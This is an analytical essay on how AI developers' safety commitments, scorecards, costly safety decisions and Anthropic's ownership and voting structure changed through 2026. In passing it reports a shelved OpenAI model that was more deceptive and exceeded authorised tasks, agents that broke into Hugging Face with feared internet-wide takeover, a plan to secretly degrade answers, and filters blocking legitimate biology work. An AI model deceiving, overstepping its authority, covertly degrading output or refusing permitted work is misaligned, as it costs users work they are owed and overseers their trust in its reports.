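On 18 November 2026, before Anthropic's listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop the pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before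 IPO* (2026). The nonprofit counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, so as a group they probably agree more that Anthropic is inconsistent than that its models are dangerous.

Anthropic answers the charge of inconsistency by pointing to its "middle way" of staying at the frontier to influence others. At the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment. This resembles the old commitment but lacks the stated trigger and consequence that made it useful to outsiders.

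The four questions used earlier to tell drift from honest revision give a mixed result for version 3.0. Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length. It had said in advance that competition could be a reason to lower its safeguards, but the conditions it had set for doing so were not met. The change spared it a potentially enormous cost. The new version discloses more to outsiders but contains less that they can enforce. "Drift" is a poor word for either the open retreat on one promise or the improvement in disclosure. It better fits the later changes to thresholds and staff access, since each was small, technical and easy to defend.

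### OpenAI

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. OpenAI has never said that a rival met this condition.

OpenAI's most measurable promise was to give Leike's team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. In May 2024 it closed the team and said its other research groups would take on the work. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had repeatedly asked for computing power and never received anything close to 20%. Because the promise was a share of 2023 computing power rather than future computing power, it shrank in relative terms as OpenAI grew. If the company's computing power rose tenfold, 20% of the 2023 total would be only 2% of the new one.

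OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in draft in December 2023 and revised it on 15 April 2025. In the revised version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are better than those in Anthropic's version 2.0, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. OpenAI also stopped tracking mass persuasion as a catastrophic risk under the framework and said it would deal with it through its usage rules instead.

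The change in OpenAI's mission wording attracted more attention than it deserves. In its tax filing for 2023, the nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, submitted in November 2025, dropped both the word "safely" and the clause about financial return. But the new wording closely follows the 2018 Charter, and neither version required OpenAI to do anything specific. The removal of the financial clause is more informative than the removal of "safely", because it came as OpenAI was turning its business into a company that investors could own shares in.

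OpenAI became stricter in 2026, with "Critical" safeguards for Astra and closer monitoring after the July break-in. Barkett and colleagues judge a change by whether safety information or rivals prompted it. By that test, the 2026 changes look like learning, unlike the 2025 clause. Anthropic's version 3.0 also fails the test, because its main stated reason is what rivals might do. But the test may be too harsh on a company that honestly believes a rival's behaviour changes which policy is safest.

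### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company revised the framework on 4 February 2025, the day Google dropped its pledge on weapons, and wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. That makes the whole framework conditional, whereas OpenAI's clause allows adjustments only in a particular case. A stricter third version, in September 2025, added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and dealt more fully with models that might resist human control.

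Google's best-known lapse was in publishing safety reports. In 2023 it joined other companies in promising the White House that they would publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to users on 25 March 2025. About three weeks later it published a first safety report, which Lovely describes as light on details. Google called the model experimental and said it would publish a full report when the model became generally available. Sixty British politicians nevertheless accused Google in August of breaking its promise. The dispute was over what counts as a release, a term Google could interpret to suit itself.

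In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and could not be made safe. Because of the word "uniquely", this rule, the framework's strictest, does not apply if a competitor has already released a model that makes the same attack possible.

xAI promised in May 2024, along with other companies at a summit in Seoul, to publish a framework by the following February. It produced a draft in time and said it would finish it within three months, but missed that deadline. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published both a final framework and a safety report for the model only on 20 August. One of its conditions for release was that a model should lie in fewer than half the cases on a particular test of honesty. The target is at least specific, which many developers' targets are not, but a company could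 meet it with a model that lies 49% of the time.

### Scorecards

Two organisations graded all five developers in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the rapid development of superintelligence, has a panel of experts grade companies on safety in general. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
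|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | D | 18% |

Anthropic came first each time, with OpenAI close behind, so a developer with a strong safety mission seems to have had better policies than its rivals. But SaferAI scored Anthropic lower than it had in October 2024, partly because version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had removed the protection against insiders. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, called that "very bad process".

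These grades mostly measure the quality of companies' promises and how much they disclose, not whether they keep their word. A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to measuring compliance by scoring 16 companies on the promises they had made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study counted only what companies had made public, so some may have had good security they didn't disclose.

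A company can raise any compliance score by dropping the promises it breaks. Suppose a developer makes ten promises and keeps eight, for a score of 80%. If it then deletes the two it was breaking, its score rises to 100% although its behaviour hasn't changed. Anthropic will find version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy easier to comply with than version 2.2. The outside review it commissions about once a year won't correct for this, because the reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

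Vague wording makes violations hard to establish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and therefore of breaking a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyberattacks, and the group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The law makes a clear promise legally riskier than a vague one, so it could encourage developers to write looser frameworks.

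### Looser promises and higher valuations

The table lists the main changes alongside each company's valuation at the time. The valuations are approximate, and whether a change tightened or loosened a commitment is sometimes a matter of judgment.

| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 | OpenAI pledges 20% of its computing power | Stricter | Superintelligence may come soon | $29 billion |
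| Sep 2023 | Anthropic's RSP 1.0 | Stricter | Risks grow with capability | $4 billion |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI's draft framework | Stricter | Risks grow with capability | $86 billion |
| May 2024 | OpenAI closes the team promised the 20% | Looser | Spread the work across groups | $86 billion |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | Stricter | Prepare for future risks | $2.2 trillion (Alphabet) |
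| Oct 2024 | RSP 2.0 | Mixed | Lessons from the first year | $18 billion |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind's second framework | Mixed | Experience and expert advice | $2.5 trillion (Alphabet) |
| Feb 2025 | Meta's first framework | Stricter | Promise made in Seoul | $1.8 trillion |
| Mar 2025 | RSP 2.1 | Mixed | Levels were too rigid | $61.5 billion |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI's revised framework | Looser on rivals | Clearer priorities, and rivals' conduct | $300 billion |
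| May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Looser | Insiders add little risk | $61.5 billion |
| Aug 2025 | xAI's final framework | Stricter | Promise made in Seoul | $113 billion (with X) |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind's third framework | Stricter | New risks | $3 trillion (Alphabet) |
| Feb 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | Rivals, politics and unclear thresholds | $380 billion |
| Apr 2026 | RSP 3.1 | Mostly clarification | Readers' questions | $380 billion |
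| Apr 2026 | RSP 3.2 | Stricter | More oversight by the Trust | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | RSP 3.3 | Looser threshold | Better description of the threat | $380 billion, then $965 billion |
| Jul 2026 | RSP 3.4 | Mostly looser | Hard to define, and sensitive information | $965 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI's stricter requirements | Stricter | More capable models | $852 billion |

In Anthropic's rows, the promise to pause disappeared as the valuation rose sharply, but that timing doesn't show whether money was the cause. Anthropic's valuation never fell between one version and the next, so any change in February 2026, whether it strengthened or weakened the policy, would have come at a higher valuation than before.

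Anything else that grew over the same period fits the pattern just as well, including the number of staff, the strength of rivals and the abilities of the models. The models' growing abilities probably affected both promises and valuations. A more capable model attracts customers, which raises the company's valuation, and it also brings the company closer to thresholds that require expensive safeguards. Promises would then become harder to keep as the valuation rose, even if no manager thought about the share price.

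The other developers don't fit the pattern well. OpenAI's commitments were stricter in late 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, than in April 2025, when it was valued at $300 billion. Google DeepMind's strictest framework came out when Alphabet was worth more than it had been at the release of either earlier version. A handful of companies is too small a sample to rule out an effect of valuation, but any effect is clearly not strong enough to determine the direction of every change.

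The timing also makes it less likely that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment to secure the February funding round. Investors had already agreed to value the company at $380 billion when it made the change on 24 February, so it didn't need the new policy to get that valuation, unless investors knew the change was coming. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, since Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion or less.

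Insiders' accounts of how they made decisions are better evidence that money mattered. Karnofsky admitted that crossing a threshold would have been "extremely damaging to the company", which shows that people who were supposed to be measuring risk were worried about what a pause would do to the business. The company would have lost customers and fallen behind rivals, which would have been a serious worry even for a company worth a tenth as much.

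## When developers gave up releases or revenue for safety

During 2026 several developers held back a model, weakened one or lost a customer, and gave safety as the reason. These decisions are evidence against a simple drift from mission toward commercial goals, to the extent that the company gave something up and a commercial motive doesn't explain the decision equally well.

### Claude Mythos Preview

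Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic first had models as capable as Mythos in February. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic gave partners in cyber defence limited access to Mythos Preview in April and made Fable 5, the guarded version, generally available on 9 June. The general release therefore came four months after Anthropic first had such a model and two months after the limited release.

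In its system card, Anthropic said it restricted the model because of its large jump in capabilities. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company said it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it offered such models widely.

Defenders used the time to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic reported that the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. But an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to a sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

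Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The lost revenue is harder to estimate. According to Exame's *Anthropic, do Claude, cresceu tão rápido que virou um problema* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May. That implies revenue of roughly $9 billion over those four months. If a general release had added 10%, waiting would have cost Anthropic about $900 million, minus whatever the partners paid.

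Limiting Mythos could also have cost Anthropic almost nothing. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) describes a suspicion that Anthropic limited the model because it couldn't handle the demand. Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. The company was short of computing power, which might explain why it waited until June. But a shortage can't explain why it still offers the less restricted version only to vetted customers, since both versions need about the same computing power.

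*Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that the US government issued the June export control order, which took both new models offline, because it believed that someone could bypass Fable 5's protections. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other public models posed the same risks. A company ends a voluntary delay when it is satisfied with its own safeguards, which may be earlier than outsiders would like.

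### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a new model.

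OpenAI probably gave up little by holding GPT-6.1 back. In mid-November, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's newest model on Epoch's capabilities index. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 back, because few businesses want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The decision is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice for safety. It is better evidence that the company's release checks had become stronger, since executives had reportedly told two worried employees earlier in the year that testing must not delay releases.

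OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before the model's limited release. The Indian Express article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in September while the company added new guardrails.

Altman's decision that month not to list OpenAI's shares in 2026, citing safety, postponed a source of money but didn't hold back any model.

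### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot reduced a model's hacking ability instead of delaying its release. To limit misuse, it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept 83% of the improvement (48 of 57.5 points).

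Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. Anyone can now run the model without the company's filters, and Moonshot can't recall it. Removing dangerous material before or during training is one of the few protections that survive this kind of release, although a skilled user could probably train some of the dangerous ability back in.

The commercial cost to Moonshot seems small. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* reports that on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi led the open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Most customers don't need a model that can attack computers, and a less dangerous model gives foreign governments less reason to ban it. Moonshot may have cared about safety, but a purely commercial company could easily have made the same choice.

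### The Pentagon dispute

The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, President Trump banned federal agencies from using Anthropic directly and gave them six months to wind down. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep military contractors from using a supplier. OpenAI signed a contract with the department that evening, according to thezvi's *AI #158*.

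The label was still in force in mid-November. A federal appeals court had upheld it in September, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Anthropic's contract with the department was worth at most $200 million, or 1.4% of a year's revenue at the February rate. The label put much more revenue at risk. *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, said Boeing could use Claude to build commercial jets but not fighters. Anthropic's revenue rate still more than tripled by May, so the lost business is hard to see in the totals.

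The stand also brought publicity. Supporters chalked messages of encouragement outside Anthropic's headquarters, and the refusal may have helped with recruitment. But management couldn't have counted on these benefits to outweigh the US government's hostility, so this is the hardest of these decisions to explain as marketing. Anthropic's principles didn't cause all of the harm it suffered, though. Negotiations had resumed when a memo leaked in which Amodei called Trump a petty dictator. He later apologised for it. thezvi thought the two sides were close enough on substance to settle.

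### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. AI had become much better at helping to build its successors, and he feared that agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first of the essay's three steps, admitting the outside evaluators, who can check whether a company is slowing down but don't slow it down. The steps that could have made Anthropic lose its lead depended on other people. The second, common standards and speed limits for developers in democracies, would need government support, and the third was an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

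Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release was consistent with the essay, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, and because Anthropic ranks Opus below the Fable models it was already selling. Fable 5.2 is harder to reconcile with the essay, because it set a record on Epoch AI's index when it came out in November.

Rivals Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the direction, and Altman matched the promise on evaluators. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a White House accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The accord calls for internal controls, a separate team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee in charge. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce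 it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. None of its measures limits how fast a company may improve its models.

By the end of November Anthropic had gone further alone. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists these steps from Amodei's second essay:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to protect the weights and improve alignment.
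- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later ones more capable.

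Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR had just found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. Even stopping all research for six weeks would have lowered the year's average only to about 1.7 times the old rate (1.9 × 46/52). Smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

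Amodei also wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. This fits the earlier two-firm example, in which a company that cares about accidents is more careful when its rival has to be careful too.

Outsiders can't easily verify any of this. As Tech Trenches points out, only Anthropic knows when it originally meant to start the training run. The delay is probably real, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The evaluators have started work, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that developers are giving them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

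Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, adding roughly $260 billion to its fully diluted valuation, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Funds that track a major stock index had to buy the shares that day, so the essay's effect is unknown. But investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss.

### Safety as a selling point

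Critics call Anthropic's warnings "doom marketing", or advertising products by describing them as dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic first raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, days after filing confidentially to go public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who thought the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train".

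Tech Trenches makes the same argument from timing, finding a launch or financing event close to each of the year's warnings. But Anthropic had so many of these events that the pattern means little. From 1 February to 30 November 2026, 54% of days fell within 11 days of at least one event, counting the launches of Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's leading models, both share-sale filings and the listing. Three warnings on random dates would all have fallen that close to an event about 16% of the time.

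METR's review is better evidence against the charge of hype. According to KSL, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much the company's progress had accelerated. A company exaggerating its models' power for publicity would probably have overstated it.

The business analyst Ben Thompson offers a subtler account in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, from June 2026. He thinks Anthropic's management sincerely believes in the danger, and that this is why the story works so well commercially. AI developers need to own the product that customers use directly, because otherwise their models become interchangeable commodities. They also need data on how people work. Thompson points out that safety can justify both aims:

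- With Fable, Anthropic began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including that of businesses it had promised not to store data for. It said this would help stop people from bypassing the safeguards and that it would not train on the data. Thompson suspects that it eventually will.
- Anthropic planned to weaken Fable's answers secretly when people used it to develop advanced language models, so as not to speed up less careful developers. This would also have hindered competitors. After criticism, it decided to hand such requests openly to an older model.

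Thompson compares the company to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for users, often correctly. He also supports Olson's explanation of Anthropic's speed. Thompson says ChatGPT's success left OpenAI "at war with itself" over whether it was a research laboratory or a consumer company, while Anthropic's staff, mission and business were aligned. He describes this conflict more specifically than Olson did, but doesn't measure how much time OpenAI lost to it.

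If he is right, a decision's commercial benefit doesn't prove that the safety reason given for it is false. But people who never have to choose between safety and commercial benefit may not notice when they start putting the business first.

### Telling the motives apart

A sincere company and a cynical one would give the same reasons in public, so the useful evidence is behaviour that would be more likely from one than from the other.

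| Decision | Evidence for a safety motive | Evidence for a commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting Mythos | Internal records tie the June release to the filters passing set tests | The records tie it to new computing power |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI also stops models whose faults customers wouldn't notice | It stops only models that would annoy customers |
| Postponing OpenAI's listing | OpenAI waits for a stated safety condition | It lists as soon as markets recover |
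| Weakening Kimi | Moonshot does it again after losing sales to a more capable rival | It restores the material |
| Limits on military use | Anthropic refuses similar requests that the public never hears about | It gives way in private |

Amodei wrote in an October post, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even when they operate through other countries. Anthropic continually loses paying customers because of these two policies. They are more revealing than the famous delay of Mythos, though they attract much less attention.

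The post lists nine costly decisions by Anthropic, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine examples of the opposite. Neither list shows how Anthropic usually decides, because each man picked examples that suited his argument. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's choices had substantial costs, but thinks Anthropic was forced into several of them for other reasons.

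Anthropic's private lobbying counts against it. A draft bill that it had been showing to Congress leaked in October. Tech Trenches reports that the bill would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and six weeks later he wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

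Anthropic has promised to extend its training delay if security and alignment have not improved enough by January 2027. To judge whether it keeps that promise, evaluators would need to see the original schedule and the standard the company set before the work began.

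## Ownership and voting rules meant to protect a mission

Executives made most of 2026's costly safety decisions voluntarily. Ownership and voting rules determine who can replace or overrule those executives. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have each tried to write rules that would stop investors from forcing it to change its mission, with very different results.

### The duty to balance

Delaware, where most large US companies register, has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. Their directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the public benefit named in the charter, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. According to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, the company must set standards for meeting its mission and report on its progress at least every two years. The law doesn't require an independent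 audit.

A court will generally accept the balance that directors choose if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $500 million and slightly lower the risk of serious misuse. One board delays the release because of that risk, while another goes ahead because it fears that a less careful rival will take the lead. The law would probably protect both. Shareholders would struggle to win a case against the cautious board over the lost sales, but this standard does very little to make a reluctant board cautious.

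Only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the balance, and they need 2% of the stock or shares worth $2 million. At the close of the first day of trading, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $35 billion. But $2 million bought only about 24,000 shares at the offer price, so many funds and a good number of employees could qualify. People badly harmed by a model can't sue under this duty if they own no shares. Everyone who can enforce the mission in court therefore owns shares, and a successful case might lower their value. They would also have very few precedents showing what they must prove.

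The law has a clearer effect when someone tries to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests. In 2026 a Delaware judge confirmed that such companies need not get the highest reasonable price when they are for sale, CNA reports.

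The legal form isn't permanent, however. Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary one if its board and shareholders with a simple majority of the votes agree, unless the charter sets a higher bar. Who holds that majority therefore matters a lot.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic told investors that its structure has no direct precedent among listed companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The structure separates voting power from financial stake almost completely. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and on thezvi's reading of the prospectus.

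| Class | Who holds it | Votes on general matters | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, most other investors, founders and staff | 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through one share | 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one share | None, but it elects and removes most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None, but it votes on certain special matters | No |
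| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's voting power from these at 1.6% after the listing. If all seven vote together, they have 50.1% + 7 × 1.6% = 61.3% of the general votes. A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

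The founders' control can end, though probably not soon. A founder loses their place in the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or doing something that justifies removal. The Class F share starts to lose its power when only two founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters story based on a draft of the prospectus. If each founder independently had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, and nobody succeeded them, the chance that two or fewer would be left after ten years would be only about 10%. With a 10% yearly chance, it would be about 54%. All seven have stayed for the first five years, so founder control could easily outlast the period in which Anthropic expects its most dangerous models.

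Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This makes a sudden change of control harder, because the whole board is never up for election at once.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to balance the company's founders and investors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. The trustees choose their own successors and can't sell the Trust's share.

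The Trust has only limited control over the seat that gives it a majority on Anthropic's seven-member board. The draft that Reuters saw gave the Trust four seats. According to the Associated Press, the later filing lets the Trust elect three directors outright, while the founders and other shareholders elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Anthropic has already put Daniela Amodei on that committee, using an exemption for companies in which one holder elects most of the board. It qualifies for the exemption because of the Trust's power over the board.

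### A disputed release

Suppose shareholders want Anthropic to release a new model, and the directors whom the Trust elected think it is too dangerous. On the published terms, the dispute would go roughly like this:

1. **The shareholders press for a release.** They have no vote on it, because Delaware law leaves the running of the company to the board and its managers. With 38.7% of the general votes, they can't replace the directors either.
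2. **Management takes a side.** If the founders who run Anthropic also think the model is too dangerous, they hold it back, and shareholders can only complain, sell their shares or sue. The Trust's directors matter only if management wants to go ahead.
3. **The Trust's three directors ask the board to order a delay.** They need a fourth vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the three seats that the founders and other shareholders fill, and those three directors would presumably back management.
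4. **The seventh director decides.** With that vote, the board can order a delay by four votes to three, and can dismiss a chief executive who ignores the order. Without it, the release goes ahead.
5. **The losing side tries to change the board.** The trustees can replace their own three directors but can't force out the seventh. The founders' 50.1% doesn't let them remove the Trust's three directors, because the Class F share has no vote on those seats.
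6. **The founders turn to the employees.** In thezvi's reading, the founders and the holders of Class E shares can together overrule the Trust. Outside shareholders can't do this by themselves, whatever they think of the release.

The Trust can therefore guarantee three votes for a delay, one fewer than it needs. An empty seat would weaken the Trust's position further if the chief executive can still break tied votes, as he could before the listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). One of the Trust's seats was empty at that time because a director had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. A safety dispute that summer could have ended in a three-three tie, which Amodei would have broken as chief executive.

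The three directors would still have some influence after losing the vote. If a director of a listed US company resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, the company has to disclose the disagreement. Three resignations over the safety of one model would alarm customers, staff and regulators, and management would probably concede a lot to avoid them. Gadinis likewise expects investors to hold a listed company accountable through their questions as much as the voting rules do. The threat of resignation may be less useful against a series of small compromises, none of which seems worth resigning over.

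Employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the staff who could help overrule the Trust are those who have pledged the most. They are probably more committed to the mission than the average employee. But they may also trust the founders more than they trust five outside trustees, in which case a strong shared mission would weaken the Trust as a check. How well the Trust is protected depends heavily on the size of the vote needed to overrule it and on how many employees have made such pledges.

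### Doubts about the Trust

Critics questioned the Trust's power well before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) likewise wrote in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. thezvi reads the new rules as moving the power to overrule the Trust from investors to the founders and staff. This is an improvement if the main danger comes from investors, but not if it comes from management.

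In October, loops complained that neither the agreement that governs the Trust nor a separate voting agreement was public, although either could limit how the trustees use their powers. The Trust does get advance notice of some events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gives its directors time to object. This notice is more useful against a sale of the company's technology than against an ordinary release, because customers and managers are waiting for the release.

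Expertise is another concern. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and their chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Narasimhan has experience in a business that must prove its products safe before selling them. But none of these people is likely to find a flaw in a technical argument about a model's behaviour without help, so they depend on what Anthropic's staff and outside evaluators tell them.

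Gadinis thinks the Trust has limited power to hold the company to its mission, because it can't make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University doubts that people inside Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about public benefit. A better voting rule wouldn't be enough if Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, is right that no company can build superintelligence responsibly on its own.

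Anthropic responds in the prospectus that the trustees have "sufficient independence" to ensure the company strikes the right balance, and that the seven founders are well suited to look after its mission. It also warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities. The Los Angeles Times reported that, at the listing, Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". The company is candid about the conflict in these statements, but it mostly asks outsiders to trust the people who will resolve it.

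### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

OpenAI's original rules gave its nonprofit board much more formal power. The board controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. It offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many owned equity and expected to sell some of it at a valuation of $86 billion, but the crisis put that sale in doubt. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* also mentions pressure from venture capitalists. Altman returned, and only one of the four directors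 who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

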